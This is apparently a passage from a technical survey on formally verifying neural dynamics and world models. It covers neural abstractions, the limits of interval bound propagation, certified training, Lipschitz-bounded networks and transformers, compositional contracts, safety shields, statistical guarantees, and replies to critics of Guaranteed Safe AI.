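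Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a small ReLU network on samples of a system's rate of change. A solver then searches the whole region for states where the error exceeds ε, and any state it finds goes into the training data. Once the solver proves that none is left, the network plus a disturbance of at most ε is a valid abstraction, meaning that every path of the real system is also a path of the abstraction. This holds because the real rate of change always differs from the network's output by at most ε, so some permitted disturbance makes up the difference.

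The verification tool SpaceEx can handle the network's linear pieces, but such tools can rarely handle more than a hundred, so the network has to be small. Training uses these few pieces efficiently. For a simplified jet engine, a network with nine pieces on average had a certified error of 0.11, compared with an error bound of 1.33 for a regular mesh with eight pieces.

For ordinary smooth systems, approximating the equations with a network wasn't worthwhile. Flow*, a tool that works on the equations directly, proved the jet engine safe in 1.3 seconds, while the neural abstraction took 215 seconds, 194 of them in the solver. But Flow*'s bounds blew up on a system with nested exponential and sine terms, while the abstraction succeeded in 308 seconds. Flow* also couldn't handle three systems with square or cube roots, which become infinitely steep at zero. The abstractions for these took 19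 to 59 seconds.

*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares piecewise-constant networks, piecewise-linear networks and smooth networks built from sigmoid functions. The table gives averages over ten runs. The error is the sum of the limits for all state variables, and "bounding" is the time needed to enclose the reachable set for one second of motion.

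| System | Network | Neurons | Error | Pieces | Bounding | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube root, 2 variables | constant | 24 | 1.97 | 73 | 16 s | 33 s |
| | linear | 22 | 0.12 | 24 | 4.4 s | 86 s |
| | sigmoid | 10 | 0.08 | 1 | 266 s | 368 s |
| Water tank, 4 variables | constant | 25 | 2.57 | 1.5 | 16 s | 232 s |
| | linear | 12 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.13 s | 21 s |
| | sigmoid | 7 | 0.35 | 1 | 30 s | 133 s |
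| Larger neural network, 2 variables | constant | 20 | 1.83 | 63 | 1.6 s | 70 s |
| | linear | 5 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.04 s | 18 s |
| | sigmoid | 3 | 0.20 | 1 | 77 s | 127 s |

The piecewise-constant networks have the simplest dynamics, and on the easiest test, a one-variable water tank, their reachable sets were the fastest to compute. On the systems in the table, their reachable sets took longer to compute than those of the piecewise-linear networks. Edwards and colleagues attribute this to the piecewise-constant networks' larger error, which widens the reachable set and makes it harder to compute. Restricting a network too much can therefore slow verification.

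The last system in the table is itself a network, with three hidden layers of tanh neurons. Flow* took 205 seconds to bound it directly. Training, certifying and bounding a five-neuron stand-in took 18 seconds in total, and each further question would take only the 0.04 seconds needed for bounding. However, every later proof has to account for the stand-in's error of 0.2.

A small model's error can vary across its inputs. When Edwards and colleagues certified a separate error limit for each piece of a piecewise-linear network, the average error fell from 0.14 to 0.07. SpaceEx then finished six of ten runs, up from three.

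Large reference networks are much harder to certify against. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters to predict the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos. They then certified that a network with 67,000 parameters stays within 0.6 of it. The proof took 89 hours and checked 3.5 million boxes. An error of 0.6 is only 1 percent of each variable's range, but each step covers just 0.02 units of time. Even if the errors only added up, 50 steps would allow a difference of 30, which is half the range. In a chaotic system, errors grow faster than that. The certificate is an achievement for networks of this size, but it is too loose to support a long prediction.

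### Functions that allow exact bounds

If every function had a network with exact interval bounds, designers could restrict themselves to such networks without losing any accuracy. For some functions this is possible. The first section's example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), has a true range of [0, 1] for x from −1 to 1, but interval bound propagation gives [−1, 2]. The same function can also be computed as

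1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x + 1))

Here the inner ReLU lies in [0, 2], so 1 minus its value lies in [−1, 1]. The outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], and the output also lies in [0, 1], which is its exact range. Both networks have two neurons and differ only in how the neurons are arranged.

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that such an arrangement exists for every piecewise-linear function of one variable that only rises or only falls. The car's drag curve rises throughout, and N does have exact interval bounds. The theorem doesn't cover a tyre's sideways force, which rises and then drops.

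Exact interval bounds are impossible for functions that both rise and fall. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two different inputs, then the interval bound for some smaller range strictly between them also contains that output.

Loose bounds can make a proof fail with only three points. Suppose a network must output a negative number at −2, a positive number at 0 and a negative number at 2, and must keep each sign up to the halfway points, −1 and 1. Its output is continuous, so it must be exactly 0 at both halfway points. Some range strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has an interval bound that includes 0, even though the true output there is always positive. The same is true of any ReLU network that meets these conditions, whatever its size or shape.

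Networks with one hidden layer have a further limit when they are verified with interval bounds. Such a network can output alternating signs at any number of points spaced two units apart, where each sign has to hold only within a distance α of its point. But Mirman and colleagues show that interval bounds can't prove this for 2/α + 5 points or more (rounding 2/α up), which is nine or more when α = 0.5.

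Tighter relaxations allow more functions. With linear relaxation, exact bounds are also possible for one-variable functions that curve only upwards, such as |x|. Methods that consider several neurons together can handle every piecewise-linear function of one variable. With two inputs, however, no method that relaxes each neuron separately can be exact even for the larger of two numbers. The obvious network is

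max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

For x and y between 0 and 1, the neuron's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2. When both inputs are 1, this bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network avoids this problem, although branching avoids it.

### Bounds that are almost exact

Other theorems seem to contradict this. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired, with interval bounds as close to exact as desired. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends this result to a broad class of other activation functions.

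The results are compatible because the positive ones always allow a small tolerance. In the three-point example, the target function could be 1 − |x| around the middle point. Between −0.99 and 0.99 it never falls below 0.01, so interval bounds accurate to 0.005 can prove that a network's output is positive there. A range up to 0.999 needs a tolerance below 0.001, and therefore a different network. Every range that stops short of 1 has a suitable network, but no single network works for all of them. The stricter limit for one hidden layer doesn't conflict with the positive theorems either, because their constructions can use more layers.

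Mirman and colleagues seem to overstate their impossibility result when they argue that it explains why certified classifiers are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. The three-point proof fails only for ranges that come arbitrarily close to the boundary between classes, while the usual tests allow a fixed, small change to each image. A world model can also accept a small tolerance, since its δ is never zero. For the tyre, a network with interval bounds accurate to 1 newton would be enough.

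Finding that network is the harder problem. The existence theorems don't guarantee that it will be small or that training will find it, and converting an arbitrary network into a form with nearly exact interval bounds is NP-hard.

### Training with tighter bounds

Certified training is the practical way to look for such networks, and it often works better with loose bounds than with tight ones. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) compares several relaxations on handwritten digits. On an ordinarily trained network, the tighter relaxations certify more images. But when each relaxation is also used for training, interval bound propagation often produces the network with the most certified images, ahead of CROWN and other tighter methods.

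The explanation is that many linear relaxations give bounds that can jump during training. They set the slope α of a ReLU's lower line to 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below, and to 0 otherwise. Consider ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + b) for x from −1 to 1. With b = 0.01, α is 1 and the upper limit is 0.99. With b = −0.01, α is 0 and the limit jumps to 2. Gradient descent works badly on a loss with such jumps because the gradient on one side does not reflect them. The interval limit is loose, but it is 2 in both cases.

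*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the example, this would turn the jump into a gradual slope that gradient descent can follow.

The paradox makes it harder to fix a large model by training it for a low L. Training with interval bounds raises δ, and training with tighter bounds may not find the better network they allow. The problem may be milder for dynamics models. Shen and Chou trained theirs with linear bounds rather than intervals and described the loss of accuracy as slight. If a tool makes a neuron's two lines parallel, their shared slope also changes gradually with the neuron's range, so the jump in the example doesn't occur.

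## Whether the restriction can hold as world models grow

World models for robots have grown far larger than any dynamics network that researchers have certified. The networks in *Nano World Models* (2026), a deliberately minimal system for predicting video, have between 39.8 million and about 460 million parameters. *μ₀* (2026) describes a model that predicts 3D motion traces and has up to 2.59 billion parameters. The model in *KineWorld* (2026) starts from Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a video generator with about 5 billion parameters.

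Wu and colleagues' certified dynamics network for the 3D quadrotor has fewer than a thousand parameters, and Shen and Chou's certified network for the pushing task has about 20,000. The video generator is 250,000 times larger than the pushing network. Mathiesen and colleagues studied a dynamics network with 4.2 million parameters, but they proved only a loose bound on how much a smaller network can differ from it.

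A video model's many inputs and repeated runs may be bigger obstacles to verification than its size. Verifiers in the 2026 competition settled most problems about networks with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs, but a video model takes in whole images, which contain many thousands of numbers. It also usually runs its network many times to produce each prediction, removing a little noise each time. A verifier would have to bound all those runs to cover a single time step.

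Making the networks larger seems to improve accuracy only modestly. In *μ₀*, increasing the size from 342 million to 2.59 billion parameters cut the prediction error by 11 percent at the shortest horizon and by 7 percent at the longest. In *Nano World Models*, a roughly twelvefold increase cut the squared error of the predicted images by about a quarter. In the invented crossover example, a lower provable Lipschitz constant outweighed a much larger difference in error. But even the smallest of these video networks is 2,000 times larger than Shen and Chou's, and nobody has shown that a network of 20,000 parameters can predict video.

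### A Lipschitz bound on two billion parameters

A built-in Lipschitz bound is the restriction most likely to remain practical as world models grow, because using it requires no search over cases. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) tested 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters. Most earlier classifiers of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping.

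Hu and colleagues blame the computation needed to keep weight matrices orthogonal during training. Their optimiser moves each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, using a fast approximation that works well when the steps are small, and removes the accumulated error after every pass through the data. They also replace convolutions with an operation that shifts some of the image features horizontally or vertically. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

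The table gives their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. BRONet is an earlier 1-Lipschitz design. LiResNet, also earlier, does not cap its Lipschitz constant at 1, but its training procedure estimates the constant and penalises high values. The radius is the largest change to the image, in Euclidean distance, that the certificate covers.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
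|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, extra training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt network has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet and a certified accuracy 3.6 points higher. The two designs also differ, so size doesn't explain all of that gain. Extra computer-generated training images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points without adding any parameters.

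A separate test on 400 of the ImageNet classes isolates the effect of size better. Hu and colleagues widened the network from 64 million to 1 billion parameters, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Each doubling of the parameters added 1.6 to 2 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers didn't help at all.

On smaller datasets, enlarging the network could reduce robustness. Quadrupling the network to 256 million parameters raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5 to 85.0 percent, but certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and the larger networks did improve once their training data included generated images.

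This is encouraging for Lipschitz networks, but it is weak evidence about how well they can model dynamics. A classifier's answer depends only on which class has the highest score. Dividing every score by a thousand changes no answer, so limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 doesn't by itself force a classifier to make mistakes. A network that predicts a force has to get the size of the force right, and if the real force changes faster with its inputs than the limit allows, the network must be wrong somewhere.

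The certificates also cover very small sets of inputs. An ordinary ImageNet picture has 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). A change of 36/255 spread evenly over all of them alters each value by less than a tenth of one of the 256 brightness levels. A reachable set is usually much wider than that. A certificate also doesn't make the answer correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

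### Attention has no Lipschitz constant

LipNeXt contains no attention layers, although most of the largest models depend on them. An attention layer takes a list of items called tokens, such as patches of an image, and updates each token using the others. For each token, the simplest kind of attention layer multiplies that token by every token in the list, including itself, and takes the exponential of each product. It then divides these exponentials by their sum to get weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens.

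Suppose the tokens are single numbers, t, a and −a, and we follow the output for t. When t = 0, all three products are 0, the weights are equal and the output is 0. With a = 10, moving t to 0.1 changes the products to 0.01, 1 and −1. The token 10 then has a weight of 0.66 and the token −10 a weight of 0.09, so the output moves to 5.8, 58 times as far as t moved. With a = 100, moving t from 0 to 0.01 moves the output by 57.5, a factor of about 5,750.

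The slope at t = 0 is (1 + 2a²)/3, which grows without limit as a grows, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. If the tokens stay within a known range, a finite constant exists, but it grows roughly with the square of the range.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the attention formula so that it has a Lipschitz constant, removed the layers that rescale signals, and capped the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. The caps work best with the optimiser Muon, which limits how much one training step can add to a matrix's norm. Shrinking the weights slightly at every step then keeps the norm below a known value.

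A transformer with 2 million parameters reached 60 percent accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text with a Lipschitz bound below 2. On internet text, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2 percent accuracy, while an unrestricted one reached 39.4 percent. When Newhouse and colleagues relaxed the restrictions enough to match the unrestricted model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

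That bound is probably much higher than the transformer's true constant, because it combines the constants of the separate parts, and tighter methods exist. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest signal inside this transformer was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted one. But a verifier can use only a bound that has been proven, and even a constant of 10 is far too high for a model that runs repeatedly, because an initial error could grow by a factor of 10⁵⁰ in 50 steps.

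Training methods can still reduce such bounds a great deal. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two small attention-free networks to classify CIFAR-10 images, and both reached 45 percent accuracy. One had a bound of 7,619, and the other, trained with Muon and a cap, had a bound of 15.2.

### Smallness against smoothness

A designer who wants tight bounds would like a network to be both small and smooth. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that the two aims can conflict. Their theorem, which they call a law of robustness, concerns n training examples with d input variables each and some random noise in the outputs. If a network with p parameters fits these examples more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least roughly

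√(nd/p)

This assumes inputs scaled so that typical ones are about a distance of 1 apart, and it leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

The proof compares the number of functions a network can represent with the chance that a given one fits the data. In many dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value at almost every input. The chance that a given function of this kind matches the noise in all n examples is therefore tiny, about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent something like exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to match, p has to be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the formula.

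A network with about a million parameters can fit a million examples with 100 input variables each, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least about 10. Lowering the constant to about 1 takes 100 million parameters. In general, a smooth fit needs about d times as many parameters as a fit alone, where d is the number of input variables.

For many neural components the conflict never arises. The car's N has one input, and its twelve neurons follow the drag curve without reproducing the noise in each speed measurement. The theorem doesn't apply there, because it covers only networks that fit the noise. It also assumes that the inputs vary in all d dimensions, and real data often varies in far fewer. A large learned model that memorizes details of millions of camera images comes much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. For such a model, a strict limit on size could make the Lipschitz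 constant larger.

### Many small components

The restriction can hold however large the world model becomes, as long as no single network in it has to grow. A model of a vehicle could contain hundreds of small networks for parts such as the tyres, brakes and battery, and a verifier could check each network separately.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda along these lines. Each component has a contract that states what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The verifier checks each component against its contract, then checks that the components' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions. The contract for N might assume a speed between 0 and 30 metres per second and guarantee a force within 1 newton of the true drag. If the developers retrain N and the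 new version meets the same contract, they don't have to verify the rest of the car again.

Splitting a model creates its own problems. If 100 components can each shift a state variable by 0.001, together they can shift it by 0.1. Passing only ranges between components also discards information about how the quantities depend on each other, as happened when the verifier bounded the car's drag and speed separately.

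Components that depend on each other within the same time step can amplify each other's errors. Suppose one network predicts a tyre's grip from its temperature, and another predicts its temperature from its grip. Each adds an error of up to δ and has a Lipschitz constant of L with respect to the other's output. If e is the larger of the two errors, it is at most δ + L · e, so for L below 1 it is at most δ/(1 − L). This bound is 2δ when L = 0.5 and 10δ when L = 0.9, and when L = 1 the argument gives no bound.

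Finding the right components may be harder than verifying them. Engineers know how to divide a car into parts such as tyres and brakes, but nobody has a list of parts for a pedestrian's decision to cross the road. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a component that turns camera images into a description of the scene can produce a correctly formatted description that is wrong. They want components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that later stages don't treat a guess as a fact.

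Delgrange would have a language model write the pieces. When an agent reaches an unfamiliar area, the language model would use a few observations to guess how the area works and write the guess as a program in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. A model checker would check the program for inconsistencies and violations of the specification, and the language model would revise it. A world model built this way would grow by adding code instead of neurons, so the size limit on each network could stay. But the checker doesn't compare the program with the warehouse itself, so a program could pass every check and still leave out the forklifts.

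### A small verified module beside a large network

A robot can also keep its large network and use a small one for the decisions that matter for safety. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's controller this way. A large model condenses camera images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, takes this list and a few safety measurements, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the robot's action.

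The verifier examines only the small network. It looks for regions of safety measurements where the action is safe for every possible list from the large model. Within those regions, the action is safe even if the large model misreads an image or an instruction. Outside those regions, a separate program called a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

The table shows the results in simulation. SmolVLA is an existing model that turns images and language into robot actions.

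| Task | Inputs to small network | Certified share of inputs | Verification time | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 66 | 99.4% | 23 s | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 23 | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 27 | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 131 | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, the robots never violated a safety rule in these tests. Corsi and colleagues call the loss of performance small, which is fair for three of the rows, but the SmolVLA robot lost 12 percentage points. On a real robot, none of the 18 trials with the shield ended in a collision, compared with 27.8 percent of the trials without it. The robot reached its goal in 61.1 percent of trials both with and without the shield.

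Even for such a small network, the verifier gives a statistical guarantee rather than a certified bound. The guarantee is that, with 99.99 percent confidence, at most 0.5 percent of the certified region is unsafe. A robot that spends much of its time in that 0.5 percent could still break the rules often.

The small network chooses actions and doesn't predict states, so the experiment is only an analogy for world models. A hybrid world model could use the same split if a few measurements and a bounded message from the large network were enough to predict whatever the specification mentions. Suppose a large network estimates the road's grip from images and outputs it as a number between 0.2 (ice) and 1 (dry asphalt). An explicit equation then gives the car's stopping distance, which at 25 metres per second is 32 metres on dry asphalt and 159 metres on ice.

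A proof that holds whatever the large network outputs must always allow 159 metres to stop, even when the network has correctly detected a dry road. If the proof relies on the network's estimate that grip is at least 0.7, it needs to allow only 46 metres, but it then depends on that estimate being right, so the split no longer keeps the large network out of the proof.

Some specifications don't fit this split. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass that a robot shouldn't put near the edge of a table. A laser scanner measures distances but can't identify the object as a glass, so the safety rule depends on the large network's perception.

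### Distilling a large model into a small one

In distillation, a small network learns to imitate a large one. Once somebody has proved a limit on how much the two networks' outputs can differ, the small network can replace the large one in later proofs, as a neural abstraction replaces a system's equations.

That proof still has to bound the large network, which is the task the designer hoped to avoid. Mathiesen and colleagues' 89-hour proof of this kind involved only three state variables. A search over boxes can't cover a model that takes images as input, because halving just 50 inputs once each gives about 10¹⁵ boxes.

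The designer can skip this proof and use the large model only as a source of training data, because safety depends on how far the small network is from the real system. Its distance from the large model matters only as a step towards bounding that error. The large model can supply examples of situations that are expensive or dangerous to record, but the small network will also learn the large model's mistakes. The designer then has to use measurements from the real system to bound the small network's model error, just as if it had been trained without the large model.

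Delgrange wants the agent to keep updating its estimate of this error while it operates. The estimate would set how many steps ahead the agent may plan with the model. The agent could plan far ahead in areas it visits often, but the verifier would not approve using the model in a rarely visited corridor. The model could then still be useful elsewhere if a small network had a large error in some places. However, nobody yet knows how to compute such estimates reliably for large state spaces.

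### Statistical guarantees

Statistical methods only run the network and look at its outputs, so they work for a network of any size. Randomized smoothing, as Brau and colleagues describe it for classifiers, runs the network on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The wider that answer's lead over the others, the larger the change to the input that the certificate covers.

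For a network that predicts a number, the equivalent is to average its outputs over noisy copies of the input. If the outputs stay within a range of width B and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4 · B/σ, whatever the network's architecture or weights. Drag in the car example spans 360 newtons, so noise of 1 metre per second gives a bound of 144, much looser than the 25 that suits the drag curve. Noise of 6 metres per second lowers the bound to 24, but averaging over that wide a spread of speeds raises the predicted force by about 14 newtons in the middle of the speed range.

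The verifier also has to estimate the average from a finite number of runs. At 99.9 percent confidence, 10,000 runs per input give the average force to within about 7 newtons, and a million runs give it to within about 0.7 newtons. Smoothing therefore avoids a loose certified bound but adds blurring and sampling error, and its guarantee has a small chance of being false.

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set limits on the model's error. To get a limit that the error of a new prediction exceeds with a probability of at most 5 percent, a designer can record the errors on 99 held-out examples and take the 95th smallest. If each example is a complete drive of 50 steps and its error is the largest along the way, the limit covers the whole drive without being multiplied by a growth factor at each step. That repeated multiplication makes large networks hard to certify over long horizons.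 Zheng and colleagues suggest putting limits of this kind into the contracts between components.

A planner that searches for new routes can invalidate the limit, as it can other statistical bounds, and each change to the controller may require a new set of test drives. Confirming a very low failure rate also takes a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one drive in 100,000 fails, the developers need about 300,000 drives without a failure. Statistical guarantees are therefore most useful where occasional failures are tolerable or a verified backup can take over.

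### Critics and replies

Some critics doubt that any of these approaches will lead to useful proofs about the real world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of Dalrymple's position paper, collects and answers their objections. It quotes Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs will apply at best to greatly simplified models, and only over short periods. On this view, restricting the networks worsens the problem because it simplifies the model further.

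The reply is that a simple model can be sound without being precise. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. One example is the simulation used to train a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and three extra springs modelled it well enough for the robot to beat most human players. However, nobody has certified the error of those springs.

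A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* finds it absurd to claim that sound models of this kind can be tight enough to be useful. The evidence so far supports the commenter for large networks. Shen and Chou, and Mathiesen and colleagues, have obtained useful bounds for systems with few state variables and small networks, but nobody has produced comparable bounds for a world model that predicts camera images of open traffic.

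The commenter also thinks that monitoring the system while it runs would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems wrong, because every proof in this field assumes a limit on model error, and a monitor can detect when the actual error exceeds that limit.

Dickson also says the field promises zero failures. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the position paper allows the specification itself to include probabilities of harm. This leaves room for the statistical methods, but a designer who uses them gives up the certainty that made proofs attractive.

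In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software but thinks that building such tools instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive. His objection is strong against a plan to replace large world models with small ones everywhere. It is weaker if the large model stays in use and a small verified one only checks for safety, but the SmolVLA robot's lower success rate shows that even this can substantially reduce performance.

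*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points to a design that needs verification only over short horizons. A simple backup controller is kept ready, and at each moment the verifier has to prove that the advanced controller's next couple of steps will leave the system in a state from which the backup can still make it safe. A more accurate network helps here because its error has little time to grow.

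The backup needs its own proof, though, and that proof covers a longer period. A car that brakes from 25 metres per second at 7 metres per second squared takes 3.6 seconds to stop, or 36 time steps. The model for those steps can be much simpler, because the car is only braking in a straight line. The model needs little more than a guaranteed minimum braking force, which an explicit equation or a very small network can provide.
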